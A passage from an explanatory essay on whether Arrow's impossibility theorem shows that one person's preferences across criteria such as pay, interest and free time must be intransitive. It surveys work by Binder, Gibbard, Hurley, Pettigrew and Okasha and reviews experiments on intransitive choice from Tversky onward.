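- She prefers A to C. Only pay ranks A above C, so pay has prevailed over the other two criteria and is decisive by itself.
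- She does not prefer A to C, so C is at least as good as A. Since she prefers B to C, she must also prefer B to A. Only interest ranks B above A, so interest is decisive by itself.

The same argument applies to a larger group split into two parts, with one part in place of pay and the other in place of interest. There are finitely many criteria, so repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive criterion, which is dictatorial.

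The general proof therefore relies on the same rankings that lead to a cycle under May's rule. The condition that the rule must handle every profile is stronger than necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical proof needs the full variety of rankings for only three of the options.

### From voters to internal conflict

May based his case for circular preferences partly on Arrow's theorem, which he applied to one person's criteria. Arrow himself later co-wrote a book on industrial decisions that involve several criteria, and other researchers have applied the theorem to engineering design and to the choice between scientific theories.

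Two works from 1986 developed the idea for a person with internal conflicts. The economist David Kelsey argued that someone with several objectives may be unable to form a transitive ranking, for the same reasons a society may be unable to. She might then satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best. On this view, satisficing can be a reasonable response to conflicting aims and need not come from laziness or a lack of time.

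Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause took their example from Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. Each soul can rank the options consistently, just as each of two voters can, and the difficulty is working out what Faust prefers from the two rankings. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, describes a later model by Krause in which a person's "character" is the method she uses to choose, given her rankings on the different aspects. Two people with the same rankings can therefore choose differently if their characters differ. As Vienneau understands the model, the rankings can also change with experience.

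The three columns of the job table describe how the offers compare on each criterion, while the woman's "character" would be her way of combining the columns. Arrow's theorem takes the columns as given and restricts how she can combine them.

### Criteria that leave some options unranked

Arrow assumed that every individual ranking is complete. This is a strong assumption about criteria, because some may not apply to every option. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, argued that for many people, being a parent is inconsistent with ranking their children against sums of money. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, therefore asked what happens when a person's values, or the parts of her identity, give only partial rankings, which are transitive but may leave some pairs of options unranked.

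Binder's first theorem concerns procedures with four properties:

- They handle every combination of partial rankings.
- The overall preference is transitive, although it too may leave pairs unranked.
- For every pair of options, there is at least one criterion that settles the matter when all the other criteria leave the pair unranked.
- If the person prefers x to y, she still does after any change in which every criterion that ranked x above y continues to do so, and no criterion that left them unranked now ranks y above x.

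The last property mentions only x and y, so it also makes the overall preference independent of other alternatives. Binder proved that if there are at least two criteria and three options, any procedure with these properties is "strongly imposed". This means there is one criterion whose strict rankings and gaps always carry over to the person's overall preferences.

The part about gaps goes beyond Arrow's theorem. When an Arrovian dictator is indifferent between two options, other people's preferences can still decide between them. But under strong imposition, if pay is the dominant criterion and leaves A and B unranked, the woman has no preference between them even if A is better on every other criterion.

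Using the other criteria to fill the gaps can create a cycle. Suppose job C pays more than job A, but job B pays partly in company shares, so the woman can't rank its pay against either of the others. Job A offers the most free time, followed by B and then C. If she goes by pay where she can and by free time otherwise, she prefers A to B and B to C because of free time, but C to A because of pay. The cycle is possible because being unranked is not transitive. Tversky's employer, who ignores small differences in IQ, can get into a cycle for the same reason.

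The second theorem uses a condition that shares power more evenly. Every criterion, not just one for each pair, must settle any pair that all the others leave unranked. With at least two criteria and more than three options, any procedure that meets this condition and handles every combination of partial rankings will sometimes produce a cycle, even though the condition seems undemanding because no criterion opposes the result.

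To see why, add a fourth job, D. Suppose A and B pay salaries while C and D pay in shares, so the woman can compare pay only within those two pairs. A pays more than B, and C pays more than D. B and C offer long holidays while D and A offer short working weeks, so she can compare free time only within these pairs. B leaves more free time than C, and D more than A. If no other criterion ranks any of the jobs, she must prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Her preferences form a cycle even though the criteria never disagree about a pair.

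Binder's third theorem shows that a restriction on the rankings can prevent this. The restriction, called Value Consistency, applies to any three options x, y and z. If some criterion ranks x above y, and some criterion ranks y above z, then there must be a criterion that ranks x above z. The four jobs violate it, because A is better than B on pay and B is better than C on free time, but no criterion ranks A above C. (Another restriction in the same article, Value Overlap, also makes transitive preferences possible.)

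When Value Consistency holds, the woman can prefer x to y whenever at least one criterion ranks x above y and none ranks y above x. Her preferences will then be transitive, each criterion will settle the pairs that the others leave open, and no criterion will dictate the result. But this procedure avoids cycles partly by leaving some pairs unranked. The original three jobs satisfy Value Consistency, yet the criteria disagree about every pair, so the procedure leaves all three unranked.

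*Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (2008) shows that Arrow's theorem extends to incomplete rankings under certain conditions. Allowing criteria with incomplete rankings is therefore not enough to escape the problem.

### An oligarchy of criteria

Another possible escape is to require less than full transitivity. A person might have transitive strict preferences but intransitive indifference. She could be indifferent between A and C and between C and B, and still prefer A to B. Transitive strict preference is enough to rule out cycles of strict preference and to make her final choice independent of how she groups the options when narrowing them down in stages.

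Some rules do meet Arrow's other conditions when only strict preference has to be transitive, but they share the unattractive feature of being oligarchies. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1969 in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, which wasn't published until decades later (Gibbard, 2014). Under every such rule, a group of voters, the oligarchs, get their way whenever they all strictly prefer the same option. If any oligarch strictly prefers x to y, society can't prefer y to x, and when the oligarchs disagree, society is indifferent. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block a law.

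For two criteria, this result follows from the earlier proof. The steps showing that if pay decides one pair, it decides the others still hold, because they use only the transitivity of strict preference. Only the last step, which ruled out indifference in every conflict, fails. So either one criterion is dictatorial, which makes it an oligarchy of one, or both criteria have a veto.

For the woman with three job offers, the oligarchs might be pay and free time. She prefers A to B because A is better on both. She is indifferent between C and either of the others because, in each pair, one job pays more and the other leaves her more free time. Her interest in the work has no effect on these comparisons, even though she finds B by far the most interesting job.

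If interest also had a veto, she would be indifferent among all three jobs, because the criteria conflict on every pair. Adding a veto can only remove preferences. The size of the advantages doesn't matter, because the rule uses only rankings. If A paid twice as much as C and left her ten minutes less free time a week, she would still be indifferent between them, and a further raise for A would not change that. In this respect her indifference is like the gaps in an incomplete preference relation, which small improvements also fail to settle.

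A person like this would have firm preferences only in easy cases, where all the criteria with vetoes favor the same option. She could not make trade-offs, which is what she needs an overall preference for. She could also end up with a job she likes less without noticing. Starting with A, she might accept C in exchange, since she is indifferent between them, and then accept B in exchange for C, although she prefers A to B.

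Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the difficulty mainly to combining two requirements. The first is that the choice must not depend on preferences about unavailable options. The second, which he calls fixity, is that a single preference relation must determine the choice whatever options are available. For the woman, fixity means that her preference between A and C stays the same whether or not B is on offer. A utility function over the jobs also satisfies fixity, since each job keeps its utility when another offer is withdrawn.

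### What follows for a particular person

Arrow's theorem is about rules that cover every possible profile. If such a rule respects agreement, ignores irrelevant alternatives and has no dictatorial criterion, it fails to give a complete and transitive ranking for at least one profile. The theorem doesn't identify that profile. The failure could be a cycle, a pair of alternatives left unranked, or the kind of intransitive indifference that appeared in the proof for two criteria.

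A particular person has only one profile at a time, and it may not produce intransitive preferences. If the jobs ranked ABC by pay, ABC by interest and BAC by free time, May's rule would give the woman the transitive ranking ABC. Arrow made the same point about majority voting, noting that only some patterns of preference give rise to the paradox. May's conclusion that intransitive preferences are to be expected therefore needs both the theorem and evidence about which rules people use and which profiles they face.

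The woman may have a utility function even with the rankings in the original job table. After thinking about all three offers, she might prefer B to C and C to A, and utilities of 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for A would represent her preferences. She might also have compared the amounts of pay and free time, which Arrow's framework excludes by admitting only rankings. To infer from the theorem that her preferences are incomplete or intransitive, we would need to know that she forms them by a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, and that her rankings are among those for which the rule fails. Whether those conditions are reasonable for a single mind is a separate question.

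## Whether Arrow's conditions hold inside one person

Arrow wrote his conditions for voters, and a condition that is fair for them may be unreasonable for criteria such as pay and free time. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised this problem for unrestricted domain, the requirement that the rule give a result for every possible combination of rankings. In *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985) and later work, she argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a person weighing moral values.

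According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of her argument is that a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. A voter may prefer one candidate today and another tomorrow, even if the candidates are the same. But the ranking of the three job offers by pay is A, then B, then C, and a different ranking would require different offers, and so different options. Arrow wanted a rule for every profile because he didn't yet know people's tastes, whereas the woman already has her offers, so only one ranking by pay is possible.

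Hurley's point is most convincing when facts about the options determine the ranking, as they do for pay and hours. It is less convincing for how interesting a job is, because that depends partly on the woman, who could get bored with job B even if nothing about the job changed.

### One rule for many choices

One reply is that the woman will face other choices. She may get three new offers next year, and she could label them "A", "B" and "C" in the order they arrive. Any combination of rankings could then occur, and her rule would have to handle it.

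The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this is not the standard reading of Arrow's framework, in which the letters stand for particular options. The nonstandard reading makes independence of irrelevant alternatives much more demanding. Suppose that this year A pays £20,000 more than B and leaves her ten minutes less free time a week. Next year, the job labelled A pays £200 more than the one labelled B and leaves her twenty hours less. If pay and free time are her only criteria, A ranks higher on pay and B on free time in both years, so independence would require her to make the same choice each time. But she could sensibly take the money this year and the free time next year.

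Another reply is that one procedure should work for different people. Binder gives this as a reason for requiring the procedure to handle every combination of rankings, since people differ in their values and identities. Binder also argues that starting with no restrictions shows which ones are needed to avoid an impossibility. This reply works better for criteria like interest, because two people can rank the same three jobs differently. But independence would then require any two people who rank A and B alike on every criterion to have the same overall preference between them, even if one person badly needs money and the other hardly thinks about it.

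### Theorems for a single profile

Some versions of Arrow's theorem need only one profile, which would avoid Hurley's objection to unrestricted domain. The economists Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved such theorems in 1976. They replaced independence with a neutrality condition. Under this condition, if the criteria within a profile divide over one pair of options exactly as they divide over another, the person must settle both pairs in the same way.

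Neutrality has no effect in the original job table because the criteria divide differently over each pair of jobs. The single-profile theorems therefore need a longer and more varied list of options, in which the same divisions recur.

With such a list, neutrality is very restrictive. Suppose the woman cares only about pay and free time. If she once chooses a better-paid job over one with more free time, she must always do so. She would have to give up twenty hours a week for £200 because she once gave up ten minutes for £20,000. She can't avoid this by being indifferent whenever pay and free time conflict, because with enough jobs on the list her indifference would be intransitive, as in the proof for two criteria.

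The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects neutrality because the condition excludes relevant information about the options. In its example, one policy moves money from a rich Peter to a poor Paul, and another moves money from a poor Peter to a rich Paul. Paul favours both and Peter opposes both, so neutrality requires the same verdict on each. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed the condition with a similar example about redistributing chocolate. Binder notes that Hurley also rejected the conditions behind the single-profile theorems, on grounds similar to her objection to Arrow.

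Neutrality would be easier to defend if the woman had only the rankings to guide her. The underlying disagreement is therefore about whether she can also consider how much better one job is than another.

### Rankings that fit together

Even a rule for many choices may not need to handle every profile. Suppose the woman is choosing between a full-time job, a four-day job and a two-day job. The full-time job pays best and the two-day job pays least, and the order is reversed for free time. She finds the four-day job the most interesting and the two-day job the least. Under May's rule, she ranks the four-day job first, the full-time job second and the two-day job third.

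These rankings are single-peaked, meaning that when the jobs are lined up by hours, each criterion has one best point and the jobs get worse in both directions from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparisons always give a transitive ranking when the number of rankings is odd and all are single-peaked along the same line. The winner is the median of the best points, here the four-day job.

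No such line exists for the original three jobs. The job in the middle would never come last, but C comes last on pay, A on interest and B on free time. Even when such a line exists, an even number of criteria can make indifference intransitive. May's rule has this effect on the woman's two rankings in the earlier proof, ABC by pay and CAB by free time, although both are single-peaked along the line B, A, C. Hervé Moulin's solution for voters was to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

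Sen's value restriction is more general than single-peakedness. Among any three options, there must be one that no criterion ranks best, one that no criterion ranks worst, or one that no criterion ranks in the middle. When three criteria rank three jobs without ties, this excludes exactly the profiles that lead to a cycle. Sen's condition inspired Binder's Value Overlap, mentioned earlier. Binder notes that under Value Overlap, majority comparison gives a transitive overall preference even when some criteria leave pairs unranked.

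But a person's criteria may not satisfy any of these restrictions. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's framework to scientists who compare theories by accuracy, simplicity and scope. He suggests that a restriction would be natural if two criteria always conflicted, so that every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy. He doubts that such conflicts are universal, or that they would always produce the right kind of restriction. If pay and free time always ranked jobs in opposite orders, for example, they would cancel out under May's rule and the woman would rank the jobs by interest. Her preferences would be transitive, but interest would be a dictatorial criterion in Arrow's sense.

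List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* considers groups of people who rank industrial policies separately by economic growth, employment and ecological sustainability. Even if the group's rankings are single-peaked on each dimension, any procedure that meets Arrow's other conditions makes one dimension dominant, meaning that when everyone ranks one policy above another on that dimension, the group must do so overall. For a single person, each criterion supplies only one ranking, which is always single-peaked on its own. The difficulty is in combining the criteria, because their rankings may not all be single-peaked along the same ordering of the options.

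### Agreement and dictatorship

The requirement to respect agreement is hard to dispute when the rankings come from a complete list of criteria. If A is better than B on pay, interest and free time, the woman could still reasonably choose B for its shorter commute, but then the commute should have been on the list.

Agreement is less decisive when the rankings come from selves with different beliefs. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the problem with two people, Isaak and Jeremy, who are choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. They don't know which of two pairs of menus the restaurants are serving tonight. Isaak thinks the first pair has a probability of 10 per cent, and Jeremy thinks it has a probability of 90 per cent. Their utilities are as follows:

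| | Italian, first menus | Italian, second menus | Thai, first menus | Thai, second menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Jeremy | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Isaak and Jeremy both prefer the Italian restaurant to the Thai. Isaak's expected utilities are 2.1 for the Italian and 1.9 for the Thai, and Jeremy's are 3.7 and 2.9. But if we average their probabilities and average their utilities, the Thai restaurant has the higher expected utility, 4 to 2.5. Pettigrew argues that a group need not preserve an agreement when its members agree for different reasons. The same reversal could happen within a person whose present and future selves hold different beliefs.

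The ban on dictatorial criteria is also questionable, since a person may want one criterion to come first. Okasha considers the similar view that scientists should always prefer the theory that fits the data better and use simplicity only to break ties. He objects that data contain noise, so a slightly better fit can be misleading. Giving pay this priority would be odd because the woman would have to accept any amount of extra work for one more pound a year.

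### Strengths of preference

Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each person's ranking with a utility function. Okasha explains that cardinal utilities don't avoid the impossibility unless they can also be compared across people. The result also applies when each function measures how good the options are on one criterion, in which case a solution requires scores that can be compared across criteria.

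The job table shows why. Suppose the pay scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the relative sizes of the gaps in pay, but nothing relates a point of pay to a point of free time. Scores of 300, 200 and 100 would then contain the same information, and so would 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00. A's lead over B is 100 points on one scale and 0.01 on another, so its size can't affect the woman's choice between them. The gap between A and B does equal the gap between B and C on every scale, but independence requires her to ignore C when she compares A with B. She can use only the fact that A pays more, which is a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

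Now suppose the scores share a common scale, so that she can compare gaps on different criteria. She can multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Even a small change in the weights can change her ranking:

| Weights on pay, interest and free time | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | A over B over C |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | B over C over A |

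Each criterion puts the jobs in the same order in both rows, so those rankings can't show which row describes her. A weighted sum meets the versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to scores. It works for any set of scores, ranks one job above another if it scores higher on every criterion, and compares two jobs using only their own scores. No criterion is dictatorial, because a large enough gap on the others can always outweigh it.

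The weights determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. In the first row, one point of pay makes up for one and a third points of free time. If the woman doubled all the pay scores, she would have to halve the weight on pay relative to the others to keep the same preferences. So we can't learn much from "pay matters most to me" unless we know how she measures pay.

Okasha describes a case in which percentage changes can be compared across criteria measured in different units: every criterion has a natural zero and no amount is negative. The woman could then multiply each salary by the weekly hours of free time and choose the job with the larger product. A job with £40,000 and 30 free hours would rank above one with £50,000 and 20, and converting the salaries into dollars wouldn't change the ranking. Okasha points out that Bayesians compare hypotheses similarly, multiplying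 each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis.

Multiplying still implies a particular trade-off, since doubling her pay would exactly make up for halving her free time. The method also needs a zero for every criterion, and it is unclear what zero interest would be. A further difficulty arises if she can measure pay but only rank jobs by interest. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that plausible conditions on combining different types of scale cannot all be met at once.

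### Grades

The woman could instead grade every job on each criterion, using the same words for all three. She doesn't need to know how large the gap between "good" and "acceptable" is, only that "good" is better. She then ranks the jobs by their median grades. The grades in this example fit the original rankings:

| Job | Pay | Interest | Free time | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
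| B | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| C | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |

She ranks B first, A second and C third, although A is better than B on two of the three criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of people is odd. The same holds for an odd number of criteria. If A's and B's grades stay the same, regrading C can't change how A compares with B.

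Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of the method, insist that voters must share a common language of grades. If one voter's "good" could be another voter's "terrible", the grades would contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's would apply. In a 2012 interview, late in his life, Arrow himself said that having voters call candidates good or bad instead of ranking them "changes the nature of voting."

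For a single person, a common language means that "good" pay and "good" free time must be equally good. This is easier than stating how many pounds an hour of free time is worth, but it still requires her to compare across criteria. The method also ignores much of what she knows. If job A's work improved from terrible to poor, for example, its median grade would stay the same. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) examines the open question of whether grades can solve the problem for scientific theories.

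### When a third option matters

Someone limited to rankings could also give up independence. One reason is that a third option can be evidence of how strong a preference is. Pettigrew compares a person who ranks five options abcde with one who ranks them acdeb. Both prefer a to b, but the second person's preference is probably stronger, because three other options rank between a and b. The Borda count uses this information by adding up rank scores.

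Pettigrew applies the idea to two people choosing careers. Each has a present self and two equally likely future selves. In both people, the present self prefers police work to library work, while both future selves prefer library work, so independence would require the two people to make the same overall choice between these careers. But the first person's present self ranks library work just behind police work, whereas the second person's ranks police work first and library work last of five careers. The expected Borda scores are 4.25 for police work and 4.5 for library work for the first person, but 3.5 and 2.25 for the second, so the first should choose library work and the second police work.

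Two common arguments for independence are weak when applied to one person. The first is that Borda voting gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by putting their favourite's main rival last, but criteria such as pay and free time can't do this. Pettigrew notes that a present self might try to influence the count by learning to hate library work, but doubts that this is possible. The second is Arrow's argument that no one can observe preferences about options that aren't available, which is no reason to ignore job B when B is a real offer.

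Other authors reject independence more generally. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames logical positivism for Arrow's decision to impose independence on ethical methods of combining preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, discuss preferences used to compare the well-being of different people and recommend rules for combining them that violate independence.

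The Borda count has a flaw, which is that its result depends on which options are on the list. In the original table, all three jobs tie. Suppose the woman gets a fourth offer, D, which ranks just below A on every criterion, so nobody would choose it over A. With 4 points for the best job and 1 for the worst, A now scores 9, C 8, B 7 and D 6, so adding D breaks the tie in A's favor.

A third option can even reverse a strict preference. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) gives an example in which a person ranks three flats on seven criteria and adds up each flat's ranks, with lower totals being better. The first flat beats the third by 13 to 15. When the second flat becomes unavailable and the person ranks the remaining two again, the third flat beats the first by 10 to 11.

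Pettigrew also thinks the number of options ranked between two others is an unreliable measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. One person might love police work and care little for the other four careers, while another loves all five almost equally. If we know how strongly they feel, we should use that information. Pettigrew therefore prefers to average utilities, which meets a version of independence without needing a third option as evidence of preference strength.

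### Comparing selves

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A person who weighs pay against free time seems better able to make this kind of comparison, because she can say how much salary she would give up for a free afternoon. A society has no single person whose preferences can settle such a trade between its members.

Pettigrew's problem lies between the two cases, because a person's past, present and future selves may value different things. Aneri is deciding whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her present values better because it allows her more independence. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. Pettigrew recommends that she decide by a weighted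 average of her different selves' utilities. He argues that for any other set of utilities, there is an alternative that is closer to what every self values.

To take an average, Aneri has to put her present and future utilities on the same scale. Pettigrew rejects several ways of doing this:

- She could imagine being each self and compare their situations. But a choice such as becoming a parent may change someone so much that the person can't imagine it accurately beforehand.
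- She could give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. But someone who thought of a new and more horrible torture would then have to assign a higher utility to eating lemon ice cream.
- She could look for two outcomes that both selves value equally. But a complete description of any outcome includes her job, and her two selves value the jobs differently.

His own solution compares differences in utility. Suppose Aneri gives a utility of 12 to being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream and 10 to being one who eats vanilla. She might judge that joining the police would raise her utility for the chocolate outcome by as much as the present gap between the two, which would make her future self's utility for it 14. Another judgement of this kind, about different outcomes, fixes the rest of her future self's scale.

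The scale needs a common zero as well as a common unit, because Aneri's choice determines which future self will exist. If she could add 100 to all the utilities of her future police self, joining the police would look better merely because she had changed the numbers.

Aneri may find such judgements difficult, especially about a self she has never been. The woman with three offers has an easier task because she can compare all the criteria from her present point of view.

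### Values with no common measure

Walasek and Brown deny that people have a common scale even for everyday choices. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index, a measure of research citations, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching have no common measure of value, the selectors can't say whether a lead of 22 in research outweighs a lead of 3 in teaching. They can use the numbers only to rank the candidates on each criterion. Walasek and Brown conclude that Arrow's theorem applies within one person and makes intransitive choices and preference reversals unavoidable.

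Walasek and Brown also discuss an objection by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection whose treatment would raise the risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept it without hesitation, which Baron takes to show that she can trade off the two risks. Walasek and Brown reply that people can choose consistently without trade-offs, by following simpler rules. A rule that ignores very small risks would also lead her to accept the treatment, but it uses the size of the risk and not just rankings. Baron's example therefore makes it hard to believe that people only ever use rankings, although it doesn't show that they have a stable exchange rate.

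Some philosophers mean something weaker when they call values incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes David Wiggins, who calls two values incommensurable if there is "no general way" in which they trade off across all situations. The woman's pay and free time could be incommensurable in this sense even if she has a definite preference between any two jobs. She might give up £5,000 for a first free afternoon and only £500 for a fifth, or judge each case on its merits. This would rule out fixed weights, but a utility function only requires her overall preferences to be complete and transitive.

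Her trade-offs could also be vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that when an overall comparison seems incomplete or intransitive, the reason may be that the dimensions can be combined in several ways and nothing settles which one is meant. The woman's weights might lie anywhere between the two rows of the earlier table. B ranks above C under all those weights, but A's position varies. She would be sure that B is better than C and unsure about A, although every precise version of her preferences would be transitive.

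### Finding the trade-offs

Arrow's theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for a system that knows only how the woman's options rank on each criterion. The system could use a Borda count, but the results would depend on which other jobs were on the list. To learn what she wants overall, it needs to know how she trades off the criteria, if she does so in a stable way.

The system could ask her how much pay she would give up for more free time, at several levels of each. It could also infer her weights from her choices between whole jobs. Suppose the scores in the job table are on a common scale and her weights add up to 1. She prefers A to B if interest has less than a third of the weight, B to C if free time has less than a third, and C to A if pay has less than a third. Any two of these preferences narrow down the weights. All three form a cycle, which no weights can produce because three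 weights below a third can't add up to 1.

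## What experiments show about intransitive choice

People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so a cycle in the woman's choices need not mean that her preferences are cyclic. Experimenters therefore offer the same person each pair many times and record how often that person picks each option.

Tversky counted one option as preferred to another if a person chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if she chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. A person can violate this condition just because her ranking changes from one choice to the next, although Tversky thought that inconsistency alone could not explain a violation.

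### Cycles from transitive rankings

Suppose that each time the woman compares two jobs, she thinks only about pay, only about interest or only about free time, each with a probability of one third. Her choices are then as follows:

| Ranking she uses | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (pay) | A | B | A |
| BCA (interest) | B | B | C |
| CAB (free time) | A | C | C |

She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although every choice comes from a transitive ranking. The pattern has the same structure as the voting paradox, with her states of mind as the voters.

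Her choices do satisfy the triangle inequality, p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Any mixture of rankings satisfies it, because the sum is an average over the rankings and no single ranking contributes more than 1. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Any other ranking has at most one of the first two preferences, so it contributes at most 1. A person who always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would violate the inequality, with a sum of 2.

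*Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, illustrates the difference with two academic supervisors. The first teaches in three buildings and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she taught that day. Her choices match the table above. The second chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. These choices look more sensible, and they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is more than 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. A mixture with the first two percentages would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

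However, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that someone with the single ranking ABC would produce the same three percentages by mistakenly choosing the less preferred option 10 per cent of the time in the first two comparisons and 30 per cent in the third. A violation of the triangle inequality therefore doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic either.

Cyclic preferences can also pass both tests. Suppose that a third of the time a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, another third of the time she has the reverse cycle, and the rest of the time she ranks A first, B second, and C third. She then chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and A over C. These frequencies look transitive, although her preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

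Which explanation is right matters for learning a utility function, because a person has a single utility function throughout only if their intransitive choices are mistakes about a fixed ranking.

### Tversky's eight participants

Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session with the five lotteries described earlier, a to e, in which the prize falls from $5 to $4 as the chance of winning rises. He was looking for students who usually took the bigger prize when two lotteries were neighbours, but took the better chance when choosing between a and e. Eight students did this, and only they took part in the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between the lotteries in all ten possible pairs 20 times. Tversky mixed in other lotteries so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers, and he did not let them declare a tie.

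The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent, and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. The fourth participant explained afterwards that he took the higher payoff when the lotteries were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

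Six of the eight had choice frequencies that violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky predicted. He judged five of these violations statistically significant. How often people chose this way depended on the lotteries. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with the original lotteries. Only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps in the chance of winning, and eight did when he narrowed the gaps in the prizes.

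In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's significance test. He had compared his test statistic with a standard distribution, which isn't valid for a hypothesis made up of inequalities, such as weak stochastic transitivity. With a corrected test, they found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. Few researchers noticed the correction, which Regenwetter and his co-authors found had been cited fewer than 25 times over 20 years, compared with more than 600 citations of Tversky's article.

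Ranyard and colleagues have since applied more accurate methods and found three significant violations, so the number has gone up again. The next table shows how the conclusion about each participant depends on the test. Each entry is a p-value, the probability of violations at least as large as those observed if the condition held.

| Participant | Weak stochastic transitivity, Tversky | Weak stochastic transitivity, Ranyard and colleagues | Triangle inequality, Regenwetter and colleagues |
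|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 2 | below 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | below 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | below 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 | below 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 6 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 7 | below 0.75 | 0.46 | no violation |
| 8 | no violation | 1.00 | no violation |

The evidence for intransitive preferences is clearest for participant 3, followed by participant 6. Participant 1's choices look just as circular, but a mixture of rankings could explain them.

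### Testing for mixtures of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that the triangle inequality is the right test of transitivity, because weak stochastic transitivity can't distinguish a person who changes her mind from one who has cyclic preferences. For up to five options, choice frequencies can come from a mixture of strict rankings if and only if they satisfy every triangle inequality. In Tversky's data, the researchers found a significant violation only for participant 3. Since Tversky had picked the eight participants for their tendency to choose in circles, the researchers thought that one violation could easily be due to chance.

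They then ran their own experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting any of them in advance. Each student made 818 choices, including practice rounds and distractors. The main choices came from three sets of five lotteries, and the students compared each pair within a set 20 times. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes raised for inflation. In another, all the lotteries had the same average payout, which made the trade-offs harder. The third had prizes such as 40 film rentals or 15 sandwiches.

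There were 54 tests, one for each of 18 students on each of three sets. Only two tests, both from the same student, showed a significant violation of the triangle inequality. Two or three would be expected by chance at the 5 per cent level. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences.

Their test could have missed some intransitive preferences. They simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities, drawn at random from all those that violate the triangle inequality, and the test detected 77 per cent of the violations. But someone who chose in a circle only occasionally would be harder to detect, and might not violate the triangle inequality at all.

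The result is also of limited help to a system looking for one utility function, because it doesn't show that each student had one ranking throughout. A good fit means that a mixture of rankings could have produced the choices, and a mixture can contain up to 120 different rankings of five lotteries. A student's preferences could have been transitive every time they chose, even if their ranking changed between choices.

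In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, a co-author of the 2011 study, reached a less favourable conclusion about transitivity. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the same data and penalise models that could have fitted almost any data. Ranyard and colleagues report that the pair found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants, and against the triangle inequality for three. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober also concluded from a wider analysis that different people need different models, and that most people, but not all, are transitive.

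### Separating mistakes from changes of preference

Researchers can't tell from choice frequencies whether a person made a mistake or changed her mind. To separate the two with a true-and-error model, they ask her the same question twice within a short session. They assume that her preferences may change between sessions but not within one, so if her two answers in a session differ, one must be a mistake.

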